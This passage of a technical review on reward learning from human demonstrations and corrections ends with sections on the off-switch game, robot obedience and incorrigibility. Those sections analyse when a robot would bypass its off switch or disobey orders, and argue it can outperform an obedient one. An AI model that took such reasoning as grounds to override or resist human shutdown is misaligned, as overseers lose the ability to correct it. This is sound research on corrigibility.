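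The researchers measured the error in the robot's inferred reward weights and the regret of the path it then chose. The robot that assumed any path was possible copied the students' flawed behaviour. The robot that considered only noisy alternatives also did worse than the new method, which had low error and chose nearly optimal paths. The students rated every method on seven-point scales for qualities such as trustworthiness, and they preferred the new one (p < 0.01).

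The robot with noisy alternatives also underestimated what people could do, so a short list of alternatives is not enough to learn what a person wants. The alternatives must also be worse in ways that matter to the person. For example, if a robot learning to carry coffee compared the person's path only with paths that wobble sideways without tilting the cup, it would learn little about whether the person wants the cup upright.

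The study gives limited support for a general rule. The method is meant for inexperienced, elderly and disabled users, but the participants were young students whose difficulties came from the researchers' set-up. All three tasks prevented people from showing what they wanted, so a robot that assumed they could show anything was bound to struggle. None of the tasks tested a user who could have done better but chose not to. Jonnavittula and Losey acknowledge that a designer has to tune settings such as λ, possibly for each environment.

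### Acting and teaching

People who know that a robot is watching may change their behavior to inform it. Milli and Dragan give the example of a robot learning whether it may walk on some grass, having already learned that the pavement is allowed. If grass is allowed, a literal person, who only wants to reach the destination, is equally likely to take either route, but a teaching person walks on the grass to show that it is allowed. If grass is forbidden, both keep to the pavement.

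Suppose the robot starts with even odds that grass is forbidden, then sees someone on the pavement. A literal robot, which assumes the person is literal, now gives a probability of 2/3 that grass is forbidden. A teaching robot, which assumes the person is teaching, is certain of it, because a teacher would have used the grass if it were allowed. If the person was literal, the teaching robot may be certain of something false, whereas a literal robot watching a teacher is only less confident than it could have been.

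Still, there are good reasons to want a robot that assumes people are teaching. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017) notes that people draw stronger and faster inferences when one person teaches and the learner takes that into account, and suggests that robots could do the same. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) continues this work with a robot that models a person as teaching a simpler robot. For the problems it considers, this much reasoning about each other is enough for an optimal result.

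Milli and Dragan define the two kinds of person and robot in steps. Let U(H, R) be the payoff when a person behaves according to H and a robot according to R. The two share the payoff, which may be the reward the robot earns or the accuracy of its inference. Starting from a literal person, H0, each step follows the same two rules:

- R_k = BR(H_k)
- H_(k+1) = IR(R_k)

BR stands for best response, the robot behaviour that earns the highest payoff with that person. IR stands for improving response, which means the person does at least as well with that robot as they did before, but doesn't have to teach optimally. R0 is therefore the literal robot, H1 the teaching person and R1 the teaching robot.

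The payoffs then have a fixed order:

U(H1, R1) ≥ U(H1, R0) ≥ U(H0, R0) ≥ U(H0, R1)

Each inequality follows from one definition. The teaching robot is the best response to a teaching person, so replacing it with a literal robot can't improve the result. The teaching person does at least as well with a literal robot as a literal person does. The literal robot is the best response to a literal person, so replacing it with a teaching robot can't improve the result either.

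The grass example shows the order in numbers. In one version of Milli and Dragan's model, a teaching person chooses each behaviour in proportion to the probability that the literal robot would then give to the truth. If grass is allowed, this probability is 1 after a walk on the grass and 1/3 after a walk on the pavement. The person therefore chooses grass three quarters of the time, and a teaching robot that sees them on the pavement is 80% sure that grass is forbidden. With log loss as the (negative) payoff, averaged over cases where grass is allowed and forbidden, the results are:

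| | Teaching person | Literal person |
|---|---|---|
| Teaching robot | 0.31 | 0.51 |
| Literal robot | 0.34 | 0.48 |

Kaufmann and colleagues say the result shows that a teaching robot with a literal person always does worse than a literal robot with a teaching person, though the proof allows ties. That comparison also involves two different people, whereas a designer has to choose a robot without knowing how people will behave. For that choice, the ranking guarantees that the literal robot's worst-case loss is no higher than the teaching robot's (0.48 against 0.51 in this example). It doesn't determine which robot has the lower average loss. Here, the teaching robot does if more than about 57% of people are teaching.

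### What happened with people told to teach

Milli and Dragan tested the ranking on data that Ho, Littman and colleagues had collected for *Showing versus Doing* from 60 crowdworkers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Participants crossed a small grid to reach a goal worth 10 points. The grid had orange, purple and cyan tiles, and each colour was either safe or lost them 2 points per step, which makes eight possible reward functions. All participants knew which colours were safe and earned two cents per point. Half simply played. The rest also learned that another person would watch their route and use it to cross a different grid, and that they would receive that person's points as a bonus.

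When people were teaching, they visited a wider variety of safe colours and went back over the same tiles more often, averaging 1.38 repeat visits compared with 0.10 for people who were only playing. They did this without losing points overall.

Milli and Dragan modeled a person who is teaching by adding to the ordinary reward a bonus for each step that raised the literal robot's belief in the true reward function. They took this model from *Effectively Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2018), along with settings chosen to produce routes resembling people's. They then measured how often each robot's most probable reward function was the true one.

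As the theory predicts, the teaching robot did significantly worse with people who simply played than the literal robot did with people who were teaching. But the literal robot also did slightly better than the teaching robot when people were teaching, which the theory does not predict. That difference was not statistically significant, so the safe conclusion is that the literal robot did at least as well. When the researchers simulated people who followed the teaching model exactly, the teaching robot did better, as expected. It lost this advantage with real people because they did not follow the model.

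One possible reason is that some people told to teach were behaving literally. The teaching model fit only 70.0% of them better than the literal model did, while the literal model was the better fit for 89.7% of those who simply played. When Milli and Dragan simulated a group in which 70% of people taught and the rest acted literally, the teaching robot's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal robot's accuracy hardly changed.

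They also tried a model in which each person switches between teaching and acting from one step to the next. An even mixture of the two fitted the whole group best, and the teaching robot was 97% accurate with simulated people who all behaved this way. Its accuracy again fell to 90% when the simulated people varied as much as the real ones did.

This explains only part of the result. At 90%, the teaching robot would still have beaten the literal one, so real people must have departed from the model in other ways. Milli and Dragan argue that the stronger reason to prefer a literal robot is that it handled these unidentified departures better. But the evidence comes from one small grid and one teaching model, and a better model might reverse the result.

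### Why better prediction can mean worse inference

Milli and Dragan gave the teaching robot a more accurate model of people, the mixture model. This model predicted the routes far better, but the robot's inferences did not improve. They explain how this can happen with a small example with nine observations, in which people have one of two goals and can behave in three ways, x, y and z.

| Behaviour | Model A: goal 1 | Model A: goal 2 | Model B: goal 1 | Model B: goal 2 | Observed with goal 1 | Observed with goal 2 |
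|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 2/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| y | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 | 2 |
| z | 0 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 4 |

Each fraction is the probability of a behaviour under one model when the person has that goal. Multiplying the fractions over the nine observations gives (2/3)^6 × (1/3)^3 for model A and (2/3)^4 × (1/3)^5 for model B, so the observed behaviour is four times as probable under model A as under model B.

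The robot's task is to work backwards from behaviour to goals. In both models x reveals goal 1 and z reveals goal 2, so only the three cases of y matter. Starting from even odds, model A gives the right goal a probability of 1/2 each time, which multiplies to 1/8, or 0.125. Model B gives it 1/3 once and 2/3 twice, which multiplies to 4/27, or 0.148. Model B predicts worse and infers better. (The paper prints the second figure as (1/3) × (2/3)^3, which would reverse the comparison, but the exponent should be 2.)

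The example depends on a wrong prior. Model A matches the observed frequencies exactly. It loses only because the robot starts from even odds, even though goal 2 accounts for six of the nine cases, and model B's error happens to offset that mistake. With the right starting odds, model A would score 0.148 and model B 0.128.

Even with a correct prior, the model that predicts behaviour better can be worse at inferring goals if both models are imperfect. If several behaviours all point to the same goal, a model that misjudges how often people choose each one predicts badly, but its inferences about the goal don't suffer. Conversely, a model that assumes people are teaching might predict their loops over safe tiles well but infer too much from the colours they never visited. A good fit to behaviour is therefore weak evidence that a robot will infer the right goals.

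Evidence from human observers supports the teaching assumption more. *Communication in Action* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment first reported in 2018. New participants saw the same routes and judged which colours were safe. Some learned that the person on screen was trying to communicate, which raised their odds of a correct answer by a factor of about 1.14. The researchers found no significant difference in this benefit between routes from people who were teaching and routes from people who were not. Human observers, at least, could allow for teaching without the harm that Milli and Dragan found in their robot. But the benefit was small compared with the effect of seeing routes from people who were teaching, which raised the odds by a factor of about 1.5.

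A designer can get much of that larger benefit without a robot that assumes people are teaching it. Ho and colleagues found in their original study that a standard learning algorithm, which assumes people are only doing the task, also learned better from people who were teaching. Milli and Dragan therefore suggest helping people teach, perhaps by keeping robots simple enough that people can predict how the robots will interpret a demonstration.

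## The case for assuming more options and more possible goals

A robot can also assume too few options or possible goals. If it overlooks something a person could have done, it learns nothing from their decision not to do it. It can also leave out the person's actual goal, and then it has to attribute their behaviour to a different one. Freedman and colleagues advise designers to err towards a large choice set (the options the robot assumes the person had), which is the opposite of Jonnavittula and Losey's advice. Work by Bobu and colleagues supports a similar case for a large hypothesis space (the goals the robot considers), and this case is stronger than the one for a large choice set.

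### Five ways to get the options wrong

Freedman and colleagues classify wrong choice sets by whether the robot's list leaves out real options, adds impossible ones, or does both. They also classify them by whether the person could have chosen the best option on either the robot's list or the real one, judged by the person's true reward function. The table gives an example of each class and the regret they measured. Option 1 is the best for the person and option 3 the worst, and the person always picks the best option they have.

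| Class | Person's real options | Robot's list | Mean regret | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2 | 0.04 | 0.49 |
| A2 | 1, 2 | 1, 2, 3 | −0.04 | 0.49 |
| A3 | 1, 2 | 1, 3 | −0.001 | 0.60 |
| B2 | 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 | 0.228 | 0.64 |
| B3 | 2, 3 | 1, 2 | 2.059 | 6.38 |

In the A classes the person could choose the best option, and in the B classes only the robot's list contains it. There is no B1, because a robot's list that only leaves out some of the person's options can't contain an option the person lacks.

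The figures come from four simulated maps of 20 by 20 squares, with lava in some places and a goal in the bottom-right corner. The robot was given the goal's value but had to infer how the person felt about lava and each extra step. For each map, the researchers collected the paths that were best under at least one candidate reward function, then drew six random pairs of lists for every class, with one list for the person and one for the robot. This gave 24 cases per class.

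In each case, a simulated person demonstrated the best path on their list. The robot drew its conclusions twice, once with the person's real list and once with the wrong one, and then acted on each. Regret is the difference between the two results, so it can be negative.

The median regret was zero in every class, which suggests that a wrong list often didn't change the robot's beliefs enough to change its behaviour. B3 stands out because of a few very bad cases. Its largest regret was 24.7, compared with 1.6 for B2 and 1.2 for A3.

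### How a robot learns the opposite of the truth

In one of the B3 cases that Freedman and colleagues describe, the person had only two bad paths to choose from and took the one with slightly less lava. The robot's list contained that path and several better ones, but not the path the person had rejected. The chosen path was therefore the longest on the list and had the most lava. The robot concluded that the person liked lava and long routes, though they disliked both.

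With a B2 list, which contained both of the person's paths and some better ones, the robot correctly inferred that the person disliked lava but still thought they liked long routes. A B2 list always includes everything the person could do, so if they had any choice, it includes something worse than what they chose. A B3 list may include nothing worse, which would make the person appear to be trying to do badly.

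The coffee example shows how much each fault matters. The novice could only spill 75% or 100% of the coffee, and a robot with that correct list gives a probability of 0.78 to "keep it upright". A robot that assumes all five paths were possible (a B2 list) gives 0.08. If it also leaves out the 100% path (a B3 list), the probability falls to 0.02, because the robot can no longer take into account that the novice avoided a bigger spill. Most of the drop comes from including the impossible paths, and making the list longer doesn't remove them.

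### When a wrong list costs nothing on average

Freedman and colleagues also prove that the expected regret of a wrong list is exactly zero under two conditions:

- The person would make the same choice whichever of the two lists they had.
- The lists are equally likely to occur either way round. If X can be the person's list and Y the robot's, the reverse is just as likely.

To prove this, let R(X, c) be the reward the robot earns if it assumes list X and sees choice c. If the person's real list is X and the robot assumes Y, the regret is R(X, c) − R(Y, c). If the lists are swapped, c stays the same by the first condition, so the regret is R(Y, c) − R(X, c). These two regrets sum to zero and are equally likely by the second condition, so the average regret is zero.

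A robot loses nothing by having the wrong list of a person's options if the person would do the same thing with either list. In that case, knowing which list they had wouldn't help the robot learn more about what they want.

The theorem applies to A1 and A2 taken together, because the best option is on both lists and the simulated person always picks it. It doesn't apply to B2 or B3, where the person would have chosen differently with the robot's list. It also doesn't establish which way a designer should err, because deliberately making lists too long breaks the second condition, and the theorem then allows regret of either sign.

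### Do the results favour a long list?

Freedman and colleagues argue that a large choice set makes A2 more likely and B3 less likely. They describe A2 as helpful because its regret tended to be negative. But with a standard deviation of 0.49 over 24 cases, the mean regret of −0.04 has a standard error of 0.10, so the advantage could easily be due to chance. The results for A1 and A2 should not count as two separate findings, because they are exact mirror images, as they would be if the researchers had used the same pairs of lists for both and swapped the roles.

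The advice therefore rests on avoiding B3. The mean for B3 is uncertain too, with a standard error of 1.3, and the single worst case accounts for half of the total regret. Without that case, the mean would be about 1.1, still well above the means of the other classes. There is also a clear explanation of why B3 can go so badly wrong, so the danger is probably real even though the figure is imprecise.

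A B3 list leaves out options the person had and includes options they never had. A designer can avoid it by fixing either fault. Adding the missing options turns it into a B2 list, with a mean regret of 0.228. Removing the extra options turns it into an A1 list, with a mean regret of 0.04. The difference between those means is within the noise, but the longer B2 list has the higher regret.

A better practical argument for listing too many options is that a designer can avoid leaving any out by including everything that is physically possible. To exclude options the person doesn't have, the designer must know the person's limits. A short list based on guesses may well miss some real options and still include some the person doesn't have.

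Even so, a long list of options did harm in one of Freedman and colleagues' experiments. On a fifth map, the simulated person considered only paths that ended at the goal, since people often take "goal" to mean the place where one should finish. The robot treated the goal as just one source of reward among several, so its list also included a path that avoided the lava and ended elsewhere. The person never considered that path and gave a long demonstration that crossed lava. The robot inferred that the person had rejected the safer path, and its regret was 0.666, almost three times the B2 average.

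This is a single constructed case, but the person's bias is more realistic than a list of options drawn at random. Freedman and colleagues acknowledge that people's options don't arise that way. How well a long list works depends on how often people have the best option available. Skilled and attentive people usually do, so for them a long list falls under A2 and is mostly harmless. It falls under B2 for novices, who often lack the best option.

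### Why an extra goal does less harm than an extra option

An extra option changes how well every candidate reward function explains the person's behaviour, because it appears in the denominator of the Boltzmann formula. An extra candidate takes a share of the probability but leaves the odds between any two existing candidates unchanged. Further evidence can still identify the person's real goal, but only if that goal is among the candidates.

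*Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a person who pushes a robot arm to keep it farther away from themselves. The robot considers its distance from the table but not its distance from people. The push also happens to bring the arm closer to the table, so the robot learns to move closer to the table.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the push moves the arm one unit away from the person and 0.4 units down. The person could also have pushed it one unit straight down or straight up, or left it alone. The reward is the distance moved in the preferred direction, beta is 5, and the robot starts by assigning equal probability to each possible goal.

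| Goals the robot can consider | Most probable goal after one push |
|---|---|
| Lower, higher | Lower (0.98) |
| Lower, higher, away from the person | Away from the person (0.95) |
| Lower, higher, away from the person, away from the laptop | Away from the person or from the laptop (0.49 each) |

The first row leaves out the real goal. Someone who wanted the arm lower would almost certainly have pushed straight down, so "lower" gives the push a probability of only 0.05. But "higher" gives it a probability of 0.0009, so the robot becomes nearly certain of "lower". A second identical push raises its confidence above 99.9%.

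In the last row, the list includes a goal the person doesn't have. The laptop is next to the person, so pushing the arm away from one moves it away from both, and the robot can't tell which the person wanted. But if the laptop is on the other side the next time the person pushes the arm away, the probability of the right goal rises above 99%. The robot needs one more correction because of the extra goal. Until then, it will probably keep the arm away from both, so the person still gets what they wanted.

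### Noticing when no known goal fits

Even a long list of possible goals may lack something the person cares about. Bobu and colleagues therefore let the robot estimate beta along with the goal. If no known goal explains a correction well, the best-fitting beta is low, and the robot learns little from the correction. This method lowers beta only for behaviour the robot can't explain, whereas Ghosal and colleagues advise a low beta whenever the true value is unknown.

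In the example with only "lower" and "higher", suppose the robot starts out giving equal probability to a beta of 5 and a beta of 0. The sideways push now makes it 91% sure that beta is 0, and the probability of "lower" rises to only 0.54 instead of 0.98. A push straight down still raises the probability of "lower" to 0.83. So the robot can learn from corrections it understands while mostly ignoring one it doesn't.

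For full demonstrations, Bobu and colleagues calculated the joint probabilities of 19 combinations of reward weights and nine values of beta. This is too slow while a person is pushing the arm, so for corrections they estimated beta from how much effort the person wasted:

estimated beta = k / (2 × λ × (|u|² − |u\*|²))

Here u is the person's push and u\* is the gentlest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount. A feature is a measurable aspect of the task, such as height above the table. k is the number of dimensions in which the person can push, and λ sets how much effort matters. Suppose there are two dimensions, λ is 1, and the robot knows only about height. A push of 1 sideways and 0.4 down gives an estimate of 1, because the person could have changed the height by the same amount without the sideways part. A push of 0.1 sideways and 0.4 down gives an estimate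 of 100.

The robot then updates the weights in its reward function, which Bobu and colleagues write as penalties:

new weights = old weights − α × w × (change in features)

α is the learning rate, and w is the probability that some known goal explains the push. If w is 1, the robot learns as an ordinary learner would, and if it is 0 the robot ignores the push. The robot works out w partly by comparing its estimate of beta with estimates from earlier pushes whose purpose the researchers knew.

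### Tests with people

Bobu and colleagues first asked 12 people to guide a robot arm carrying a cup. When the task was to keep the cup away from a laptop, which was one of the goals the robot could consider, 10 of the 12 demonstrations led it to infer the right goal with high confidence. When the task was to keep the cup away from the person's body, which was not one of those goals, the robot remained unsure of every goal and inferred the lowest values of beta.

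The method failed when people started from a different position. Some paths that avoided the person's body also avoided the laptop, and from these the robot confidently inferred that people cared about the laptop. Other people ignored the laptop, and their demonstrations correctly left the robot unsure. Combining all 12 demonstrations made the robot less confident, but it still leaned towards inferring that people cared about the laptop.

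Another 12 people each gave the arm single pushes to change its distance from the table, its distance from them or the angle of the cup. The researchers calculated what the robot would have inferred with different features in its hypothesis space. The estimated beta was significantly higher when its hypothesis space included the feature the person was correcting (p = 0.0017).

The main test was a user study in which 12 people corrected the robot as it learned. They did four tasks, using both the new method and a standard one with a fixed beta. The robot had the relevant feature in two of the tasks and lacked it in the other two. When the robot lacked the feature, regret was significantly lower with the new method (p = 0.001). When it had the feature, regret did not differ significantly between the methods (p = 0.9991).

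Participants also reported less unintended learning with the new method (p = 0.0046), but they did not find the robot significantly better at completing the task or understanding what they wanted. This makes sense, because a robot that ignores a correction avoids learning the wrong thing but still doesn't do what the person asked. The 2018 and 2020 papers give identical statistics for this study, so together they provide one piece of evidence. The participants were aged 18 to 30, and 10 of them had technical backgrounds.

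Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that a robot using their method can't tell from a low estimate of beta whether the real goal is missing from its hypothesis space or the person doesn't choose as the Boltzmann formula predicts. The method also works less well as the hypothesis space grows, because a robot that can consider many goals will usually find one that fits a single correction. Adding goals therefore makes the real one less likely to be missing, but makes its absence harder to detect without a larger and more varied set of corrections.

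### What a longer list of goals costs

The laptop example assumed that later evidence would distinguish the real goal from the superfluous one. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, show what can happen when it doesn't. They trained neural networks to predict rewards from simulated comparisons, then trained robots to maximise the predicted reward.

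In one task, a simulated robot arm had to reach a target. The network that learned the reward received all the information it needed, along with irrelevant details such as the speed of each joint. After training on 52,326 comparisons, it correctly predicted 96.6% of new ones. But a robot trained on its rewards reached the target only 10% of the time, compared with 83% for a robot trained on the true reward. The first robot folded its arm and spun as fast as it could, because speed and reward happened to be slightly correlated in the data. Performance improved almost steadily as the researchers removed irrelevant inputs.

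The data was less varied than the number of comparisons suggests. There are exactly 52,326 ways to pair up 324 motions, so the comparisons probably covered only a few hundred different motions. More comparisons of the same kind would not have shown that speed was irrelevant.

Missing information was also very harmful. In a second task, a robot fed a patient with a spoon. The robot succeeded 97% of the time when the reward network had every relevant feature. When the network could not observe the food, success fell to 4%, because the robot brought the spoon to the patient's mouth but spilled the food. A robot trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without observing the food, so the learned reward caused the failures.

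These results show that superfluous features can do more than slow learning. If they are correlated with what people want and the robot later acts in ways that break the correlation, they can mislead it as badly as a missing feature can. However, the networks could combine their inputs in almost any way and learned a single reward function. A robot that weighs a short list of goals and keeps track of its uncertainty is better protected against this error.

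Sometimes the person has to give a different kind of feedback to break the correlation. In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026) simulated a table with a laptop that the robot should avoid and a cup beside it that it could ignore. From movements of the robot arm alone, none of their models learned that only the laptop mattered. When the researchers kept the robot's path fixed and moved the laptop away, one of the models learned something close to the true preference. They generated all the feedback themselves, so we don't yet know whether users would give this kind of feedback naturally.

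Designers can also shorten the list of inputs for each task. In *Masked IRL*, Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025) gave a robot 19 numbers describing the positions and rotations of its hand, a table, a laptop and a person. They used a language model to identify which numbers were relevant to the user's instruction, and training penalised the learned reward for depending on the others. The robot performed up to 15% better than with earlier methods that used instructions, and needed as little as about a fifth of the demonstrations. This gives a rough idea of how much extra data a robot can need when irrelevant inputs are left in.

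*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) compares several faults in a robot's features, scoring the resulting behaviour from 0 (worst possible) to 1 (best). A method that could add features but not remove them scored 0.95 when the only fault was an irrelevant feature, such as the distance to a fridge. It scored 0.59 when a feature was too narrow, for example when the robot avoided the stove but the person wanted it to avoid everything hot. A goal can therefore be partly missing even when the robot's list of possible goals includes something similar.

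The same method scored 1.00 when the robot only lacked a feature, but 0.59 when it lacked one and had an irrelevant one. Another method scored 0.43 in the second case. It started with an exhaustive list and removed whatever seemed irrelevant, which is close to what a generous designer would do. The researchers' method, which can add, broaden and remove features, scored at least 0.91 in all seven scenarios. In longer simulations with five corrections in a row, the other methods got worse as irrelevant features accumulated.

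Including a goal on the list doesn't guarantee that people will show the robot they have it. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, describe someone who demonstrates how to carry coffee and concentrates so hard on keeping the cup upright that they pass the laptop at varying distances. The robot may conclude that they don't care about the laptop. Merker and colleagues model this with a separate beta for each feature:

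P(path) ∝ exp(sum of beta_i × weight_i × feature_i(path))

If beta_i is 0, the weight on feature i has no effect on the probability of any path, so the demonstrations contain no information about that weight. The robot can't tell whether the person doesn't care about the feature or wasn't paying attention to it. Merker and colleagues' robot looks for features that vary widely between demonstrations, tells the person which ones it is unsure about, and asks for new demonstrations with those in mind.

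This also works best with a short list. Features that nobody cares about vary widely too, so the robot would waste people's time by asking about them. It also has to compare every set of neglected features, and the number of sets doubles with each feature added, from 1,024 for ten features to more than a million for 20. Merker and colleagues therefore use a language model to favour features that people are likely to care about. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) continues this work by studying how a robot should resolve such gaps once it has found them. Both papers assume that the relevant features are already among the candidates, so neither method would help the person who wanted the arm farther from them.

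## The case for treating people as competent when they give instructions

Most of the evidence so far concerns what a learner concludes from people's behaviour, but a robot may also have to decide whether to follow an order. If it assumes that people often choose badly, it draws only weak conclusions from what they do, as Ghosal and colleagues recommend. But it also has less reason to stop when someone says "stop", because the order may be another mistake.

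### The off-switch game

The standard model of this problem comes from *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016). A robot is considering an action that is worth some amount, U, to a person. The person knows U, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot moves first and has three options:

- It can act at once, bypassing the person (by disabling its off switch, for example).
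- It can announce the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off.
- It can switch itself off.

Both players receive U if the action goes ahead and 0 if it doesn't. The robot is trying to do what is best for the person, so it has no interest of its own in staying on. Its incentive to wait is the value of waiting minus the value of the better alternative:

Δ = E[P(allow | U) × U] − max(E[U], 0)

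E is the average over the robot's beliefs, and P(allow | U) is the probability that the person allows an action worth U. The robot should wait if Δ is above 0.

A person who never errs allows good actions and stops bad ones, so a robot that waits for their decision can't do worse than one that acts or shuts down immediately. Waiting is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be good or bad, even if it is almost sure the action is good. But a robot that is certain of U learns nothing from the person, so any chance of a human error that matters makes waiting worse than deciding for itself. Waiting is also pointless if the person's decision is unrelated to U, as when lightning cuts the power.

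For the cases in between, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that the robot's beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The incentive to wait then becomes:

Δ = σ² × E[slope] − |μ| × P(override)

The slope is how quickly the chance of permission rises with U, and an override is a decision that goes against the robot's own best guess. The first term is what the robot gains because overrides depend on U, and the second is what it would lose if they came at random. The robot therefore defers if it is uncertain enough about what the person wants and thinks the person is good enough at choosing it.

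A self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool meets neither condition. The car has little uncertainty about what it should do and the toddler can't judge its driving, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say it would be irresponsible to show the child an off switch. They also find that making a robot more uncertain than the evidence justifies strengthens its incentive to defer but makes it less useful, especially when it has more actions to choose from.

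### What a wrong estimate of competence costs

Suppose an action is equally likely to be worth +2 or −1. A robot that acts without asking gets 0.5 on average. The person knows which value is correct but makes the wrong decision with probability e. If the robot waits for the person to decide, it gets an average of 2(1 − e) when the action is worth +2 and −e when it is worth −1, or 1 − 1.5e overall. Waiting is better if e is below 1/3.

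| What the robot assumes | Average if e is really 0.1 | Average if e is really 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| e = 0.1, so it waits | 0.85 | 0.40 |
| e = 0.4, so it acts | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Underestimating the person loses 0.35, while overestimating them loses 0.10. Underestimating also has the larger worst-case loss if people do no worse than a coin toss. Acting alone then loses at most 0.5, when the person would have made no mistakes, and waiting loses at most 0.25, when the person decides at random. But if people can do worse than chance, perhaps because someone has misled them, waiting can lose as much as 1, and its worst-case loss exceeds that of acting alone once e can exceed 2/3.

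Which mistake is worse also depends on the payoffs. If the good outcome is worth 5 instead of 2, acting alone yields 2 on average. Acting when the AI should have waited then loses at most 0.5, while waiting for someone who decides at random loses 1. When the odds are even and people do no worse than chance, underestimating them has the larger worst-case loss only if the possible gain is less than three times the possible harm.

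Distrust leads a robot to override people only when it already favours acting. If the possible harm exceeds the possible gain, as when an action is worth either +1 or −2, the robot's best option without a person's help is to switch itself off. In that case, a robot that distrusts people is useless, but it doesn't defy them.

*The Off-Switch Game* uses the Boltzmann formula, in which people rarely make costly mistakes. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, allow any pattern of errors and show that the value of waiting is

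P(good) × P(allow | good) × average gain − P(bad) × P(allow | bad) × average loss

(Their printed theorem has the probability of stopping a bad action in the last term, but their proof correctly uses the probability of allowing it.) The theorem separates two mistakes that e treats as equally likely. In the example with +2 and −1, a person who wrongly stops 30% of good actions but allows no bad ones lowers the average from 1 to 0.7, while one who allows 30% of bad actions but stops no good ones lowers it only to 0.85. Even someone who approves everything leaves the result the same as if the robot had acted alone. For a robot that already favours acting, the main risk is therefore people who stop it needlessly.

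These calculations assume that asking is free. If asking costs 0.2 in the example, the person's error rate must be below 1/5, not 1/3, for waiting to be worthwhile. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, a 2022 post by Freedman and Gleave, lists free feedback among the assumptions on which the off-switch result depends, along with a rational person and a game that the two play only once. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the framework behind the game, and a corrigible system is one that lets people correct it or shut it down.)

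### How a low beta can be both cautious and presumptuous

The same example works with beta in place of e. Under the Boltzmann formula, the robot waits only if it assumes a beta above about 0.42. If the person's true beta is 1, waiting yields about 0.75, so a robot that assumes a beta of 0.4 acts alone and loses 0.25.

To see how this relates to cautious inference, suppose the robot has asked and the person has said "stop". If the robot assumes an error rate of 0.1, it lowers its probability that the action is good from 50% to 10%. The action is then worth −0.7 on average, so the robot stops. If it assumes an error rate of 0.4, it lowers the probability only to 40%. The action is still worth 0.2 on average, so the robot carries on unless something forces it to obey or it receives a second, independent order to stop.

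The second robot is more careful if we judge it only by its beliefs. But it draws only a modest conclusion, so it stays close to its starting beliefs, which favoured acting. Log loss and entropy don't measure this danger, because it depends on what the robot does by default.

But a low beta also gives the robot a reason to wait. The robot learns less from the person's past behaviour, so it remains more uncertain about what they want, and a larger σ in the formula above increases the incentive to wait. Which effect is larger depends on how much behaviour the robot has seen and how it interprets the order itself. The robot need not use the same beta for both past behaviour and the order, because a person who is clumsy with a joystick may still be very good at knowing when to press a stop button.

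### Why a robot might do better than obey

A robot could avoid this problem by following every order, but then it could never do better than the person giving the orders. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) compares such a robot with one that treats orders as evidence of what the person wants. In each round, the person orders an action and the robot decides whether to carry it out. If the person gives the right order nine times out of ten, a robot that has learned their preferences from the good orders can recognise the bad one.

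Milli and colleagues prove that the best possible robot never does worse on average than an obedient one, and that the two are identical only if the person never errs. In their simulations, the person chose among ten actions that differed in ten features. A robot that inferred what the person wanted obeyed most orders at first, then disobeyed more often as it learned, until it followed only the orders that were best. When people were less reliable, the robot took longer to learn what they wanted but eventually gained more from ignoring their orders.

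The proof assumes that the robot has the right model of the person, and Milli and colleagues examine what happens when it doesn't. If the model leaves out a relevant feature, the robot obeys too rarely and can do worse than one that always obeys. If the model includes irrelevant features, the robot obeys more than it should, but it still does better than one that always obeys and eventually learns to act as well as possible.

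A robot that infers what people want follows an order only if some reward function it can consider makes that order the best choice. Suppose its reward functions depend only on speed, and each makes more speed either always better or always worse. Then "as fast as possible" or "as slowly as possible" can be the best choice, but a medium speed never can, so the robot treats an order to drive at a medium speed as a mistake. Adding features to the reward functions gives the robot more ways to interpret an order as sensible.

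This supports the case for a long list of possible goals, though the test conditions were favourable. The simulated features varied independently, so the irrelevant ones couldn't mislead the robot the way joint speed misled the robots trained by Tien and colleagues.

Milli and colleagues also suggest a way to detect missing features. The robot obeys unconditionally at first, for ten orders in their experiment, and checks whether it could have made sense of each order on its own. If it often couldn't, it keeps obeying. This improved the results when features were missing and did no harm when they weren't.

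A wrong beta changes the robot's behaviour if the robot averages over the posterior, which is the theoretically best method. If it instead uses only the reward function that best fits the orders, a wrong beta rescales the rewards without changing which action the robot chooses. Milli and colleagues therefore suggest that this simple method may be safer.

But relying on a single best estimate creates another problem if the robot has to decide whether to ask. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) ran 1,000 simulations in which a robot learned from 30 noisy preferences and then chose whether to act, do nothing or defer. A robot that used a single estimate never deferred, as their theory predicts for any person who sometimes errs. Three versions that tracked their uncertainty sometimes deferred, and they made similar decisions despite calculating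 uncertainty differently.

The two results are compatible. In the game that Milli and colleagues study, the robot receives the order before it acts and uses it to update its estimate of what the person wants. In the simulations by Benavoli and colleagues, the robot has to predict whether a further decision by the person would help. If it treats its estimate as exact, it predicts that the person can only introduce mistakes. Benavoli and colleagues also show that if messages carry any penalty, a robot without uncertainty won't defer even to someone who never errs.

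### When trust in the person is not enough

A robot can ignore a person's orders even when it assumes that the person gives the right order more than 99% of the time. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, constructs a game where this happens. The robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky action worth 2 to half of all people and −50 to the rest. Only the person knows which group they are in.

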